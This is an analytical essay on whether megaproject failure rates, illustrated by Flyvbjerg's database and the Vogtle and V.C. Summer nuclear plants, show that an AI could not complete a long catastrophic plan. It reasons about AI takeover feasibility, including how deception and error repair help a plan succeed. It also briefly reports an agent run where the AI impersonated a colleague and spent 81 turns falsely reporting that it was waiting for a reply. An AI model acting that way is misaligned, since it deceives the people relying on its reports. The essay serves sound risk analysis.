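# What the failure rates of large projects suggest about risks from long-horizon AI plans

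## The argument from failed projects to AI risk

Most large projects cost more or take longer than their planners forecast. This is true of dams, railways, power stations, weapons programmes and big software systems, across countries and in both private firms and public bodies. In one database of about sixteen thousand projects, only 0.5% met their forecasts for cost, time and benefits together. Many military campaigns, which are also large plans with many parts, end in defeat for the side that began them.

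This record bears on a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies now sell agents: systems that work on a task by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing the next action, sometimes for hours or days. Some researchers fear that a future agent will pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and that it will seize power or cause mass deaths along the way. Doing so might take a plan that lasts weeks or months. A sceptic can answer that plans of that length go wrong for everybody. In numbered premises, the sceptic's argument is:

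1. Large human projects usually fail.
2. They fail because long plans have many steps, and any step can go wrong.
3. An AI's long plans would have many steps too.
4. So an AI would need implausible reliability to carry out a catastrophic plan.

People who study AI agents make similar claims about today's systems. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which tests where agents break down as tasks grow, describes how a small error rate per step compounds until an agent that handles short tasks well fails almost every time on long ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that the usual takeover scenario needs an AI whose actions keep serving one goal over a long horizon. They ran models on the same tasks many times and split the errors into bias (the same wrong outcome each time) and variance (different outcomes on different runs). The longer the models reasoned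 or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. But a model can make fewer errors overall while a larger share of them is random, and an agent that fails rarely and at random can still finish a long plan.

### What counts as failure, and what counts as length

The word "fail" in the first premise covers three outcomes. A project can overrun, meaning that it exceeds its forecast cost or time, and still achieve its aim. The Sydney Opera House, for example, opened years late and far over budget, but has drawn audiences for half a century. A project can also be abandoned before it delivers what it was for. Finally, a project can be finished and still miss its aim, like an airport that opens on schedule but attracts no airlines.

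The difference between finishing late and failing matters a lot for AI risk. A plot planned to take six months still succeeds if it is completed in eighteen. The delay protects the victims only if it exhausts the plotter's resources or gives somebody time to notice.

A plan's length can be measured in three ways. Calendar time runs from the start of the plan to its end. Human working time is the number of hours a person would need to do the work. The number of dependent steps is how many steps must go right in sequence, each relying on the last. A plan can easily be long on one measure and short on another. A whisky distiller waits twelve years for a cask but does little work on it. A thousand volunteers who each spend an hour transcribing a page of an old census do about six months of full-time work in one afternoon, and an error on one page doesn't affect the others. A long sum worked by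 hand takes a few minutes, but one wrong digit early on makes the total wrong.

Researchers on AI agents use more than one of these measures. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) uses the time a human would take, however long the AI runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single count is enough and illustrates this with a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but the damage came from the only two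 that changed anything outside the agent.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, because repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Building projects similarly get longer when they go wrong, so a bad record among long projects does not by itself show that their length caused the trouble.

### The serial formula

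The claim about implausible reliability comes from a short piece of arithmetic. Take a serial plan, one in which every step must succeed for the whole to succeed. Give each of its *n* steps the same step reliability *p*, meaning the probability that the step succeeds. Then:

success = *p*ⁿ

If each step has a 99% chance of success, a 100-step plan succeeds 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

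| Number of steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Sceptics point out that, at a fixed success rate per step, an agent is less likely to finish a longer plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) examine how much longer a plan can be when that rate improves. They rearrange the formula to find the longest plan that an agent can finish with probability *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the success rate per step. The chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps when *p* is 99%, and at 693 steps when *p* is 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible plan about ten times longer.

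So a claim that a long plan is implausible needs a probability and something to compare it with. A phone's processor carries out billions of operations a second, many of them dependent on earlier ones, and almost never gets one wrong. Its job is far easier than deceiving a government, but it shows that having many steps is not enough to make a plan fail.

A 99% success rate per step means little unless we know how much work a step contains. In Forethought's simple model, an hour-long task has the same chance of success whether it is counted as one sixty-minute step or six ten-minute steps, because each shorter step is more reliable. If someone divides a plan into 1,000 steps instead of 100 but still assumes 99% per step, the plan looks more than 8,000 times less likely to succeed, even though the work is the same.

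Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of AI catastrophe, calls a family of such mistakes the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky objects that forecasters forget to judge each stage assuming that all the earlier ones went well, overlook other ways of reaching a stage, and avoid probabilities near 100%. These errors make any outcome look impossible if forecasters divide it into enough stages.

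Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the prospects for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) drew the same criticism, replied that his probabilities did allow for the earlier stages. He had left out other routes on purpose because one seemed far more likely than the rest. Kaufman has a point, since multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if they are correct. But an argument that starts from round figures of 99% and 1,000 steps still needs evidence for those figures.

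### Independence and repair

The formula also assumes that steps fail independently and are equally reliable throughout, and that no failure can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions when they use it.

The 37% figure assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. Without that assumption, a plan of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time could have any success rate from 0 to 99%. If the only possible failure is a power cut that ruins every step at once, the plan succeeds 99% of the time. If the steps compete for supplies and exactly one of them, at random, always fails for lack of them, the plan never succeeds, even though each step still succeeds 99% of the time.

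Repair means noticing a failed step and correcting it before it ruins the plan. If an agent repairs nine in ten failed steps, its effective reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. Retries and parallel routes can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues give a slightly more realistic model, in which an error first contaminates the work and only later destroys it. They assume that each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error and that an existing error has a 5% chance per step of destroying the work. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance per step of repairing the error, about 60% do. They chose these values for illustration, so the model shows how much repair can matter, but not how much repair real agents do.

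The evidence from AI agents gives the sceptic some support on this point. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies nearly 7,000 mistakes in software and computer-use tasks and concludes that the main danger in a long task is that agents rarely catch and correct their first mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Because both percentages come only from failed runs, they show that agents miss chances to recover but not how often agents take them.

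The hazard rate describes all this more generally. It is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. Drinking glasses in a café hardly wear out, but they break when somebody drops them. If a glass has a 1% chance of breaking each day, then a glass that has lasted a year faces the same 1% tomorrow as a new one, and about half of any batch will have broken after 69 days. This constant hazard rate gives the serial formula again, with days in place of steps. A car tyre has a rising hazard rate because its tread wears down. A new employee's hazard rate of quitting may fall after the first few months. When the rate changes, the chance of surviving the whole task is the product of the chances of surviving each successive unit.

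People may do better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. Forethought points to tests in which people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may have corrected earlier mistakes, or the figures may mix weak performers, who fail early, with strong ones, who account for most of the successes on long tasks. Either way, knowing that a task has many steps is not enough to predict how fast the success rate will fall.

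### Forecasts and reference classes

Chains of possible mishaps also help to explain why planners are surprised so often. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even after long experience of projects that ran late. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with twenty independent ones at 5% each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Planners who think through the details of their own project tend to miss this, and their safety margin is usually too small because they adjust their first estimate too little. Kahneman and Tversky recommend asking how long similar past projects, called the reference class, usually took. Buehler et al. (1994) describe how people believe that their predictions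 are generally unrealistic and still make an optimistic one for the next task.

The planning fallacy is an error in forecasting. If the forecast was too low, a project will overrun even when everyone on it works perfectly. Overruns are therefore partly the result of bad forecasts, and an agent that misjudges its schedule may still achieve its goal.

Choosing a reference class for an AI's plan is harder than choosing one for a building. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the trade-off with the sales of a new book. The widest class, all books of the same general type, gives the best statistics but may mix cases too different to compare. Books by the same author are a closer comparison, but the new one may sell far more or far fewer copies than any of them. No AI has carried out a catastrophic plan, so there is no close class. Large construction projects offer thousands of cases, but nearly all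 were done in the open with permits and contractors. Coups and secret plots are closer in purpose, but people carried them out, not AIs. Runs by AI agents involve the right kind of agent, but the work is usually much shorter and more harmless.

A failure rate from one class therefore cannot simply be applied to another, but the causes of failure might carry over. Some come from the people and organisations involved, such as tired workers, rival contractors or a politician who needs a low first estimate, and an AI might avoid them. Others, such as an opponent who reacts or a fact that nobody can learn in advance, may be present whoever makes the plan. So the first question to ask about the human cases is which causes of failure would affect any agent.

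The second question is which kinds of harm need a long plan. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* says that the time horizon an AI would need depends on how quickly it could take over. An AI that cares only about fetching coffee in the next five minutes would have no use for a takeover that takes longer than that, and the essay says many takeover plans would probably require a fair amount of patience. Other harms might need only short plans, and a three-step plan with a 99% chance of success at each step succeeds 97% of the time.

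## Sixteen thousand large projects measured against their forecasts

The 0.5% figure comes from a database started in the 1990s by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen. He wanted to know how often big projects deliver what their planners promise and found that nobody had collected the data, so he and his team spent five years gathering records of 258 transport projects. By 2023, when he and the journalist Dan Gardner published *How Big Things Get Done*, the database had grown to more than 16,000 projects of about 25 types from 136 countries, including dams, Olympic Games, software systems and wind farms.

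In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) adjust for inflation and compare what each project cost with the forecast that decision-makers had when they committed the money. They take figures only from written records, such as owners' accounts and auditors' reports, and reject interviews and newspaper stories. They think this makes the sample look better than projects in general, because an organisation that keeps good records and shares them is probably well run. Their measure of benefits is cruder. For a railway, they compare the number of passengers in the first year with the forecast. Välilä notes in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (2024) that the database is not freely accessible, so outsiders can't easily check any of this.

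In an interview with Mind Tools (2023), Gardner said that a little under half of the projects kept to their budgets, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Project Controls Online gives lower figures for a sample of 3,022 projects. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) has the latest figures.

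| Projects in the sample | On budget | On budget and on time | On budget, on time and with the promised benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,022 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| More than 16,000 | just under half | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| More than 22,000 | 50% | 8% | 0.5% |

Flyvbjerg calls this pattern of repeated cost overruns and delays the "iron law of megaprojects." *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that nine in ten megaprojects go over budget. But that figure is for projects that typically cost a billion dollars or more, and many in the full database are much smaller.

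### Averages and fat tails

The size of the overrun depends heavily on what people are building. Friedemann, in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, quotes the appendix to Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book, which gives average cost overruns of 238% for nuclear waste storage, 157% for the Olympics, 120% for nuclear power and 1% for solar power. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2024), in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, took nearly the same averages from the database and added the share of projects that kept to their budgets:

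| Type of project | Average cost overrun | On or under budget | Over budget by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 9% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| Information technology (IT) | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Dams | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Rail | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Roads | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Wind power | 13% | 45% | 7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 61% | 0% |

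Most IT projects in the table cost no more than forecast, but their average overrun is 73% because 18% of them went over budget by more than half. According to the book, the average overrun in that group was 447%, which adds about 80 percentage points to the average for all IT projects. The other 82% must therefore have come in about 9% under budget on average.

IT projects also affect the headline figures, because they make up nearly half of the 11,011 projects whose costs Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou compare. About 49% of the whole sample kept to budget, but the share would be about 40% without the IT projects. The sample of 3,022 may look so much worse partly because it has a different mix of project types.

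The distribution for IT has a fat tail, meaning that extreme cases are common enough to dominate the average. Wealth also has a fat tail. If the richest person alive walks into a room of a hundred people, the average wealth in the room becomes roughly that person's fortune divided by 101. The tallest person alive would barely change the room's average height, because human height has a thin tail.

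Flyvbjerg's team describes the tails with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects that cost more than *x* times their forecast falls in proportion to 1/*x*^α. A smaller α means a fatter tail. Percival reports an α of 0.92 for IT in *When IT Projects Go Wild*. At that value, about 53% of the tail projects that exceed any given multiple of their forecast also exceed twice that multiple. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou found an α of 2.63 for solar power and three similar project types, at which only 16% do.

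When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. Real projects have finite costs, but the average of a sample may keep rising as researchers add more projects. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of 27% among 1,471 IT projects. In a later sample of more than 5,000, the average was 73%. The later sample may contain different kinds of IT project, but a few more extreme overruns would be enough to raise the average that much.

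Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, attribute this tail to chain reactions between components that depend on each other. Many small, unrelated mishaps wouldn't usually produce a tail like this, because good and bad luck would partly cancel out. Flyvbjerg found that risks had compounded one another in a similar way when he studied the worst high-speed railways for the planners of a British line. The causes were ordinary risks that every project already had on its list, such as archaeological finds and late design changes, rather than the terrorism or strikes he had thought he might find. Early delays did the most harm because more of the work was still to come. An AI's plan could have the same weakness if its parts depended on each other like this.

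The length of a project seems to matter less than its type. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that the average cost risk of public-sector IT projects rose by 4.2 percentage points with each extra year. Part of that increase may be because projects in trouble take longer. Even if length causes all of it, the increase per year is small compared with the 119-point gap in average cost overrun between solar and nuclear power.

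### Why repeated work does better

Flyvbjerg thinks the best explanation for that gap is modularity, meaning that a project consists of similar units that depend little on each other. Workers on a solar farm install thousands of panels. If they wire one badly, the rest still work, and they can wire the next one better. Most nuclear plants are custom-built for one site from a huge number of parts that must all work together, and nobody can run half a plant for a year to see what needs changing. Flyvbjerg says in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Lego* that people are very bad at getting things right the first time because they learn by trial and error.

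A big project can be partly modular. The architects of the Empire State Building kept its floors as similar as they could, so the crews repeated much the same work on each of the 102 storeys and got faster as they went up. The building cost $41 million, against an estimate of $50 million.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou tested the idea by comparing four modular types (solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines) with the other 19 types in their sample. The average overrun was 12% for the modular group and 54% for the rest. Overruns exceeded 50% in 8% of the modular projects and 19% of the others.

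This evidence is weaker than it looks. There is no reliable measure of modularity, so the researchers used their judgement to decide which project types were modular, and the four they picked have the smallest average overruns in their table. That comparison was bound to favour modularity. IT projects also make up more than half of the other group. The researchers found a combined α of 0.97 for that group and concluded that non-modular projects carry unlimited risk. But *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) had found that IT was the only project type with an α of 1 or less, so the result may mostly be about IT projects.

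The mechanism is still plausible. Repetition shows the builder whether the last step worked, and separate units stop a mistake from spreading. Neither advantage depends on the builder being human, so an AI would benefit from both if its plan consisted of thousands of similar small jobs. It would have neither if its plan had only one chance to work, unless it could rehearse.

### Optimism and deliberate understatement

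Flyvbjerg has two main explanations for why forecasts are too low. One is optimism, including the planning fallacy. If a schedule slips because builders dig up a Roman villa, he blames the planners for assuming the ground would be empty. People who think their project is unlike any other seem especially prone to such optimism. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,300 IT projects and found that managers' belief in a project's uniqueness was uncorrelated with how unusual it was but strongly linked to poor performance.

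The other explanation, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation, is that people who want a project deliberately lower the estimate to get it approved. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment", and that nobody would approve anything if they knew the real cost. The film director Elia Kazan described using a similar tactic to get a studio to fund a film. He hired the actors, built the sets and spent so much of the studio's money that its president could only protest.

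Optimism and deliberate misrepresentation can produce the same forecast, so cost records alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. Flyvbjerg thinks psychology dominates when little is at stake and politics matters more as the sums grow.

An AI that had to ask people for money or computers would have the same motive as Brown's colleagues to understate the cost. If it already controlled the resources it needed, it would have nobody to persuade and so no reason to understate the cost. Optimism is harder to rule out, because an AI could also misjudge how hard a plan is.

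Choosing between plans can also produce low forecasts, even if no one lies or is optimistic about any single plan. Suppose ten possible plans would each cost 100, and the estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20. The lowest estimate will be about 69 on average, so a planner who picks the plan that looks cheapest will typically overrun by nearly half. Flyvbjerg makes a related complaint about public projects, where the ones that look best on paper win approval. Any agent that chose among uncertain estimates would have this problem unless it corrected for the effect of selection.

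For someone who deliberately underestimates the cost, though, an overrun can be a sign that the plan worked. Kazan wanted the film made, and the studio paid for it. Cases like this count as broken promises in Flyvbjerg's database, but in some of them people carried out a long plan by misleading those who could have stopped it, and got what they wanted. A sceptic who cites the database to show that an AI's deceptive plan would fail is therefore counting some successful deceptions as failures.

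### When an overrun is a failure

Every Olympics since 1960 with usable cost records went over budget. All of them took place, and only Tokyo 2020 was late, because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Budzier and Flyvbjerg suggest that the fixed opening date helps to explain the cost. The organisers can't postpone the Games or drop events, and the host city has promised to cover any extra cost, so they solve problems by spending more. Montreal went 720% over budget in 1976 and took thirty years to pay off the debt, but the project succeeded if its goal was to hold the Olympics that summer.

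The Australian state of Victoria, by contrast, cancelled the 2026 Commonwealth Games when the estimated cost of hosting them rose from A$2.6 billion to A$6–7 billion. In this case the overrun did lead to failure, because the people paying were able to stop. An AI with plenty of spare resources and nobody able to halt it would be in a situation closer to Montreal's than to Victoria's.

A project can also meet its targets and still fail. Alexander Budzier, who works with Flyvbjerg, describes a German supermarket company that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. The system went live on time and won industry awards, but fifteen months later a new chief executive scrapped it because it didn't suit the business.

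Välilä asks whether forecast errors as large as those Flyvbjerg found show that the projects were a waste. In a sample of 1,603 projects, costs were on average 43% above forecast and first-year benefits 17% below. Suppose a bridge is forecast to cost £100 million and produce benefits of £20 million a year. If it misses both forecasts by these averages, it costs £143 million and produces £16.6 million a year. Over 25 years, discounted at 4% a year, those benefits are worth about £259 million, so the bridge is still worth building, though it does less well than forecast.

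Välilä ran this kind of calculation 1,000 times, varying the discount rate between 4% and 10% and the expected first-year benefits between 10% and 50% of the construction cost. The average project's benefits exceeded its costs in 87.5% of the runs. Rapid bus lines did worst, at 51%, though the sample contained only six of them. These percentages depend on ranges that Välilä admits are somewhat arbitrary, and the model leaves out running costs and wider benefits, so the results don't measure how many real projects were worthwhile. They do show that a project can miss its forecasts by a wide margin and still be worth the money.

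*Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) has better evidence for one type of project. Chapman, who also works at Oxford, used public records for all 138 major road schemes completed in England between 2001 and 2016. The median overrun was 2.4%, and 42% of the schemes were on or under budget. Of the 131 with data on benefits, 93% delivered benefits at least equal to their costs.

Chapman objects to the iron law because other researchers can't check claims that rest on a private database, and because averages exaggerate how badly a typical project goes. In a Norwegian study of 620 road projects, for example, the mean overrun was 7.9% and the median 2.0%. The first objection seems right to the extent that the data remain closed. As for the second, a treasury that pays for every project, including the disasters, should use the mean, but the median is better for judging what usually happens.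 The two sides disagree less about roads than the argument suggests, since 42% of road projects in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's own table came in on or under budget. Roads are also among the easier things to build, so Chapman's results are weak evidence about nuclear plants.

### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman had a more cheerful theory about low forecasts, which he called the hiding hand. In his theory, planners underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their ability to solve them. They start projects they would never have begun if they had foreseen the difficulties, then invent solutions when they get into trouble. The Sydney Opera House fits the theory well. When the judges chose Jørn Utzon's design, he hadn't consulted any engineers, and nobody knew how to build the curved shells of the roof.

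Flyvbjerg replies that such cases are rare, and that they seem typical only because people remember the rescued projects and forget the others. In 2021 he and Dirk Bester published a study of the accuracy of cost-benefit forecasts, which bears on the hiding hand although it did not test it. The Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021) reports their finding that, on average, unexpected benefits did not make up for unexpected costs. The types of project with large cost overruns also tended to have large shortfalls in benefits.

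This is good evidence against the claim that ignorance of a project's difficulties does more good than harm. But Hirschman also made a smaller claim, that people can often find a way through unforeseen trouble, and Flyvbjerg's averages don't contradict it. Thousands of projects in the database went over budget and still opened. The smaller claim is about whether a plan in trouble can be repaired, and for an AI's plan that matters more than whether it was good value.

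### What the 0.5% measures

Planners could raise the share of projects that finish on budget just by forecasting higher costs. Budzier and Flyvbjerg calculate that an Olympic host would need to add 118% to its bid for an even chance of staying within budget, and 273% for a four-in-five chance. If past hosts had all added 273%, about four-fifths of the Games would count as on budget, even though they would have cost the same.

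The success rate also depends on how many promises a project must keep. Flyvbjerg once estimated that one megaproject in a thousand is a complete success. *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects* (2025) recounts that he took a one-in-ten chance of meeting each target (budget, schedule and promised benefits) and multiplied the three. The 0.5% comes from real projects, but it too includes only those that met all three targets. If planners had also promised a number of local jobs, the share would probably be lower, even though the projects would be no worse. A railway that costs slightly too much and opens a month late counts as a miss, as does one that opens ten years late and stands empty.

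So the 0.5% is the chance that all three forecasts hold, and the chance of reaching a goal could be far higher. To estimate that, we would need to know what share of started projects were finished and did roughly what they were meant to do. We can't get this from Flyvbjerg's cost figures, because they run from the decision to invest until the project goes into use, so they leave out abandoned projects. Chapman's 93% is closer to this measure, but it also covers only finished schemes.

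## Two nuclear plants of the same design: one finished late, one abandoned

On average, nuclear power projects cost more than twice their forecast, but an average can't show how a delay grows or why some late projects survive. Two plants in the American South come close to a controlled comparison. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia and V.C. Summer 2 and 3 in South Carolina are all AP1000 reactors. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 and was the lead contractor at both plants, where construction began at about the same time. Vogtle's reactors were finished seven years late and now supply electricity, while Summer's remain unfinished.

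Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to be easier to build than older plants. Its safety systems rely more on gravity and less on pumps, and factories would make large sections, called modules, for crews to join on site. According to the Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), which engineers wrote for the staff of Georgia's utility regulator, companies applied between 2007 and 2009 to build seven pairs of AP1000s. The cost estimates assumed that these plants would share the engineering and a module factory. By August 2017 only the Vogtle pair was left, so its builders never got the repetition that helps make solar farms predictable.

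The monitors put Vogtle's original cost at about $10 billion without financing, while the U.S. Energy Information Administration gives a total of $14 billion. The construction magazine ENR reports $9.8 billion for Summer. Both sets of owners had fixed-price contracts that left Westinghouse to pay for overruns, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Summer's owners stopped work on 31 July that year, when the project was about 64% complete, according to Power Magazine's *SCANA, Santee Cooper Abandon V.C. Summer AP1000 Nuclear Units, Citing High Costs*. Vogtle's owners continued, and Unit 3 opened on 31 July 2023, followed by Unit 4 in 2024, according to Southern Company's *Vogtle Unit 4 enters commercial operation* (2024).

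| | Vogtle 3 and 4 | V.C. Summer 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost, without financing | about $10 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Original opening dates | April 2016 and April 2017 | 2017 and 2018 |
| Opening dates forecast after the bankruptcy | November 2021 and November 2022 | 2022 and 2024 |
| Outcome | opened 31 July 2023 and 29 April 2024 | owners stopped work on 31 July 2017 |
| Money spent, with financing | about $31 billion | about $9.6 billion |

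The Associated Press calculated the $31 billion, which appears in Value the Markets' *A second new nuclear reactor is completed in Georgia*. Adding the $3.7 billion that Westinghouse paid to get out of the contract brings the total to nearly $35 billion.

### How the delay grew

In 2015 lawyers for Summer's owners hired the engineering company Bechtel to assess the project. Bechtel's *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016) traces much of the trouble to the drawings. Westinghouse said its design was 94% complete, and its partner, Chicago Bridge & Iron (CB&I), said 82.5%, but 15 to 18 months of detailed design remained. Crews often couldn't build what the engineers had already drawn, and they asked for changes faster than the engineers could settle them. The engineers also had to finish the rest of the design, so correcting one drawing could delay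 another.

Late design changes also held up the modules. In May 2014 managers had one of them, CA20, placed in its building with as much as half the assembly work still to do. Seventeen months later, crews were still working on it in a cramped space where they couldn't use the lifts available in the assembly hall.

Meanwhile, workers spent time waiting instead of building. Each morning a foreman had to collect the paperwork for the day's job. For concrete work, it typically filled three volumes, each at least three inches thick. If anything had changed in the past 24 hours, the foreman waited for an engineer to update the paperwork. Crews took about an hour to start work. Managers had offered overtime to attract workers, and many people worked 58 hours a week. But Bechtel cites studies in which people on 60-hour weeks were producing only 40 hours' worth of work after two months.

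The project was advancing by 0.5% a month, but the schedule required 1% and would soon require 2.5% to 3%. At 0.5% a month, building the whole plant would take nearly 17 years. Bechtel relied on information from the companies it was assessing and didn't verify most of it, but its staff also spent over a month on site and saw the slow starts themselves.

Vogtle had similar problems later, during testing. After the bankruptcy, Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Vogtle's main owner Georgia Power, took over the work. It set dates that the Vogtle Monitoring Group thinks it could never have met, then tried to save time by testing parts of the plant early. Crews would pull a single cable to a component so that testers could try it. When the crews pulled the remaining cables, they often damaged the first one and had to redo the work.

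Southern Nuclear also counted electrical work as finished before anyone had inspected it. By March 2022, more than 25,000 inspection reports were incomplete. Inspectors later found that many cables broke a rule that keeps backup circuits apart so that one fire can't disable both. Reactors usually go from hot testing to loading fuel in six months, but Unit 3 took 18. One state monitor estimated that the paperwork backlog alone delayed the project by several months and added about $500 million to its cost, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

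Managers hired more workers to catch up, but didn't have enough jobs ready for them. They wanted 13 weeks of work prepared in advance and never had more than six, so workers spent thousands of hours idle. Between January 2021 and February 2022, the owners spent about $2.6 billion, yet the estimated cost of finishing rose by $200 million.

Every month of delay to both reactors cost about $100 million in management and support, before interest. The monitors attribute about $1.7 billion of a $4 billion overrun after 2018 to delay and $2.3 billion to inefficient work and mistakes. Costly delays encouraged shortcuts, which caused more delay. Interest also compounds. If an owner borrows $10 billion at 5% and repays nothing until the plant opens, the debt is $12.8 billion after five years and $18 billion after twelve.

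The group that had struggled to keep its first reactor on any schedule learned from it and did better with the second. The Current's *Sparks fly at hearing on Georgia Power project* (2023) reports that Unit 4 passed a functional test in 42 days, about a third of the time Unit 3 had needed. The monitors say managers had corrected many of the earlier practices by then. For example, they required senior approval before anyone tested part of an unfinished system.

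### Why joined schedules slip more than their parts

Suppose a crew can't start until ten things have arrived, such as drawings, steel, a permit and a crane. If each has an independent 90% chance of being on time, all ten are on time only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If a late item is always a month late, each item is three days late on average, but the crew starts about 20 days late on average. Early deliveries don't make up for this, because the crew has to wait for the last item.

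The chance is higher than 35% if the items tend to be late together, but a shared cause can also delay a whole site at once, as the unfinished design did at the Summer plant.

Planners can protect themselves by ordering early, but doing so caused problems at Summer. Equipment arrived early while construction fell behind, so the equipment sat in storage longer than its makers had planned. Bechtel found that paper labels had rotted or fallen off pipes, and that stock records were only 48% accurate. When staff couldn't tell what was in stock, they ordered more.

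When stages follow one another, their delays can add up. The Vogtle Monitoring Group started from Southern Nuclear's own targets of May 2021 and May 2022 and added the delays it expected:

| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| Mechanical installation | 2 months |
| Electrical installation, including the wait for mechanical work | 4 months |
| Installation work overall | 7 months |
| Handing systems over for testing | 5 months |
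| Testing and start-up | 4 months |
| Total | 22 months |

This sum gave March 2023 for Unit 3 and March 2024 for Unit 4, and the reactors opened four months and one month after those dates. It is less impressive than it looks, because the seven months for overall installation may count some of the earlier delays twice, and because the monitors set it out in 2023, when most of the outcome was known. But in a June 2018 review, when the official date for Unit 3 was November 2021, the monitors had already estimated August to December 2022, without any allowance for surprises.

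So an outsider could see years in advance that the schedule was wrong, and part of Vogtle's overrun reflected a bad forecast. In the monitors' opinion, Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, was determined to finish and probably made its estimate too low. That would be an example of what Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation.

### Why Vogtle's owners continued and Summer's stopped

After the bankruptcy, the owners of the two plants forecast similar final costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina* reports that South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) expected its share of Summer to cost $9.9 billion, while Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility, expected its share to cost $8 billion plus $3.4 billion in interest. Without that interest, the total is about $18 billion, compared with the $17.1 billion that Vogtle's owners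 expected without financing. The figures may treat money from the contractor differently, and ENR estimated about $25 billion for Summer by scaling up Santee Cooper's total with interest. Still, the forecasts alone don't explain why one plant went ahead.

Westinghouse's parent company, Toshiba, helped cover the losses at both sites. It agreed to pay Summer's owners nearly $2.2 billion, and Vogtle's owners received $3.7 billion. Vogtle's owners, unlike Summer's, also had US government guarantees for billions of dollars of loans.

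Santee Cooper's refusal to continue decided the outcome at Summer. Davis (2017), in *SCANA, Santee Cooper Halt V. C. Summer Nuclear Plant Construction*, reports that the two owners studied the remaining cost separately and that Santee Cooper decided to stop before its partner, SCE&G, did. SCE&G had considered finishing just one reactor, but Santee Cooper wouldn't pay for either. Santee Cooper has no shareholders to absorb a loss, and it said its customers couldn't bear the cost.

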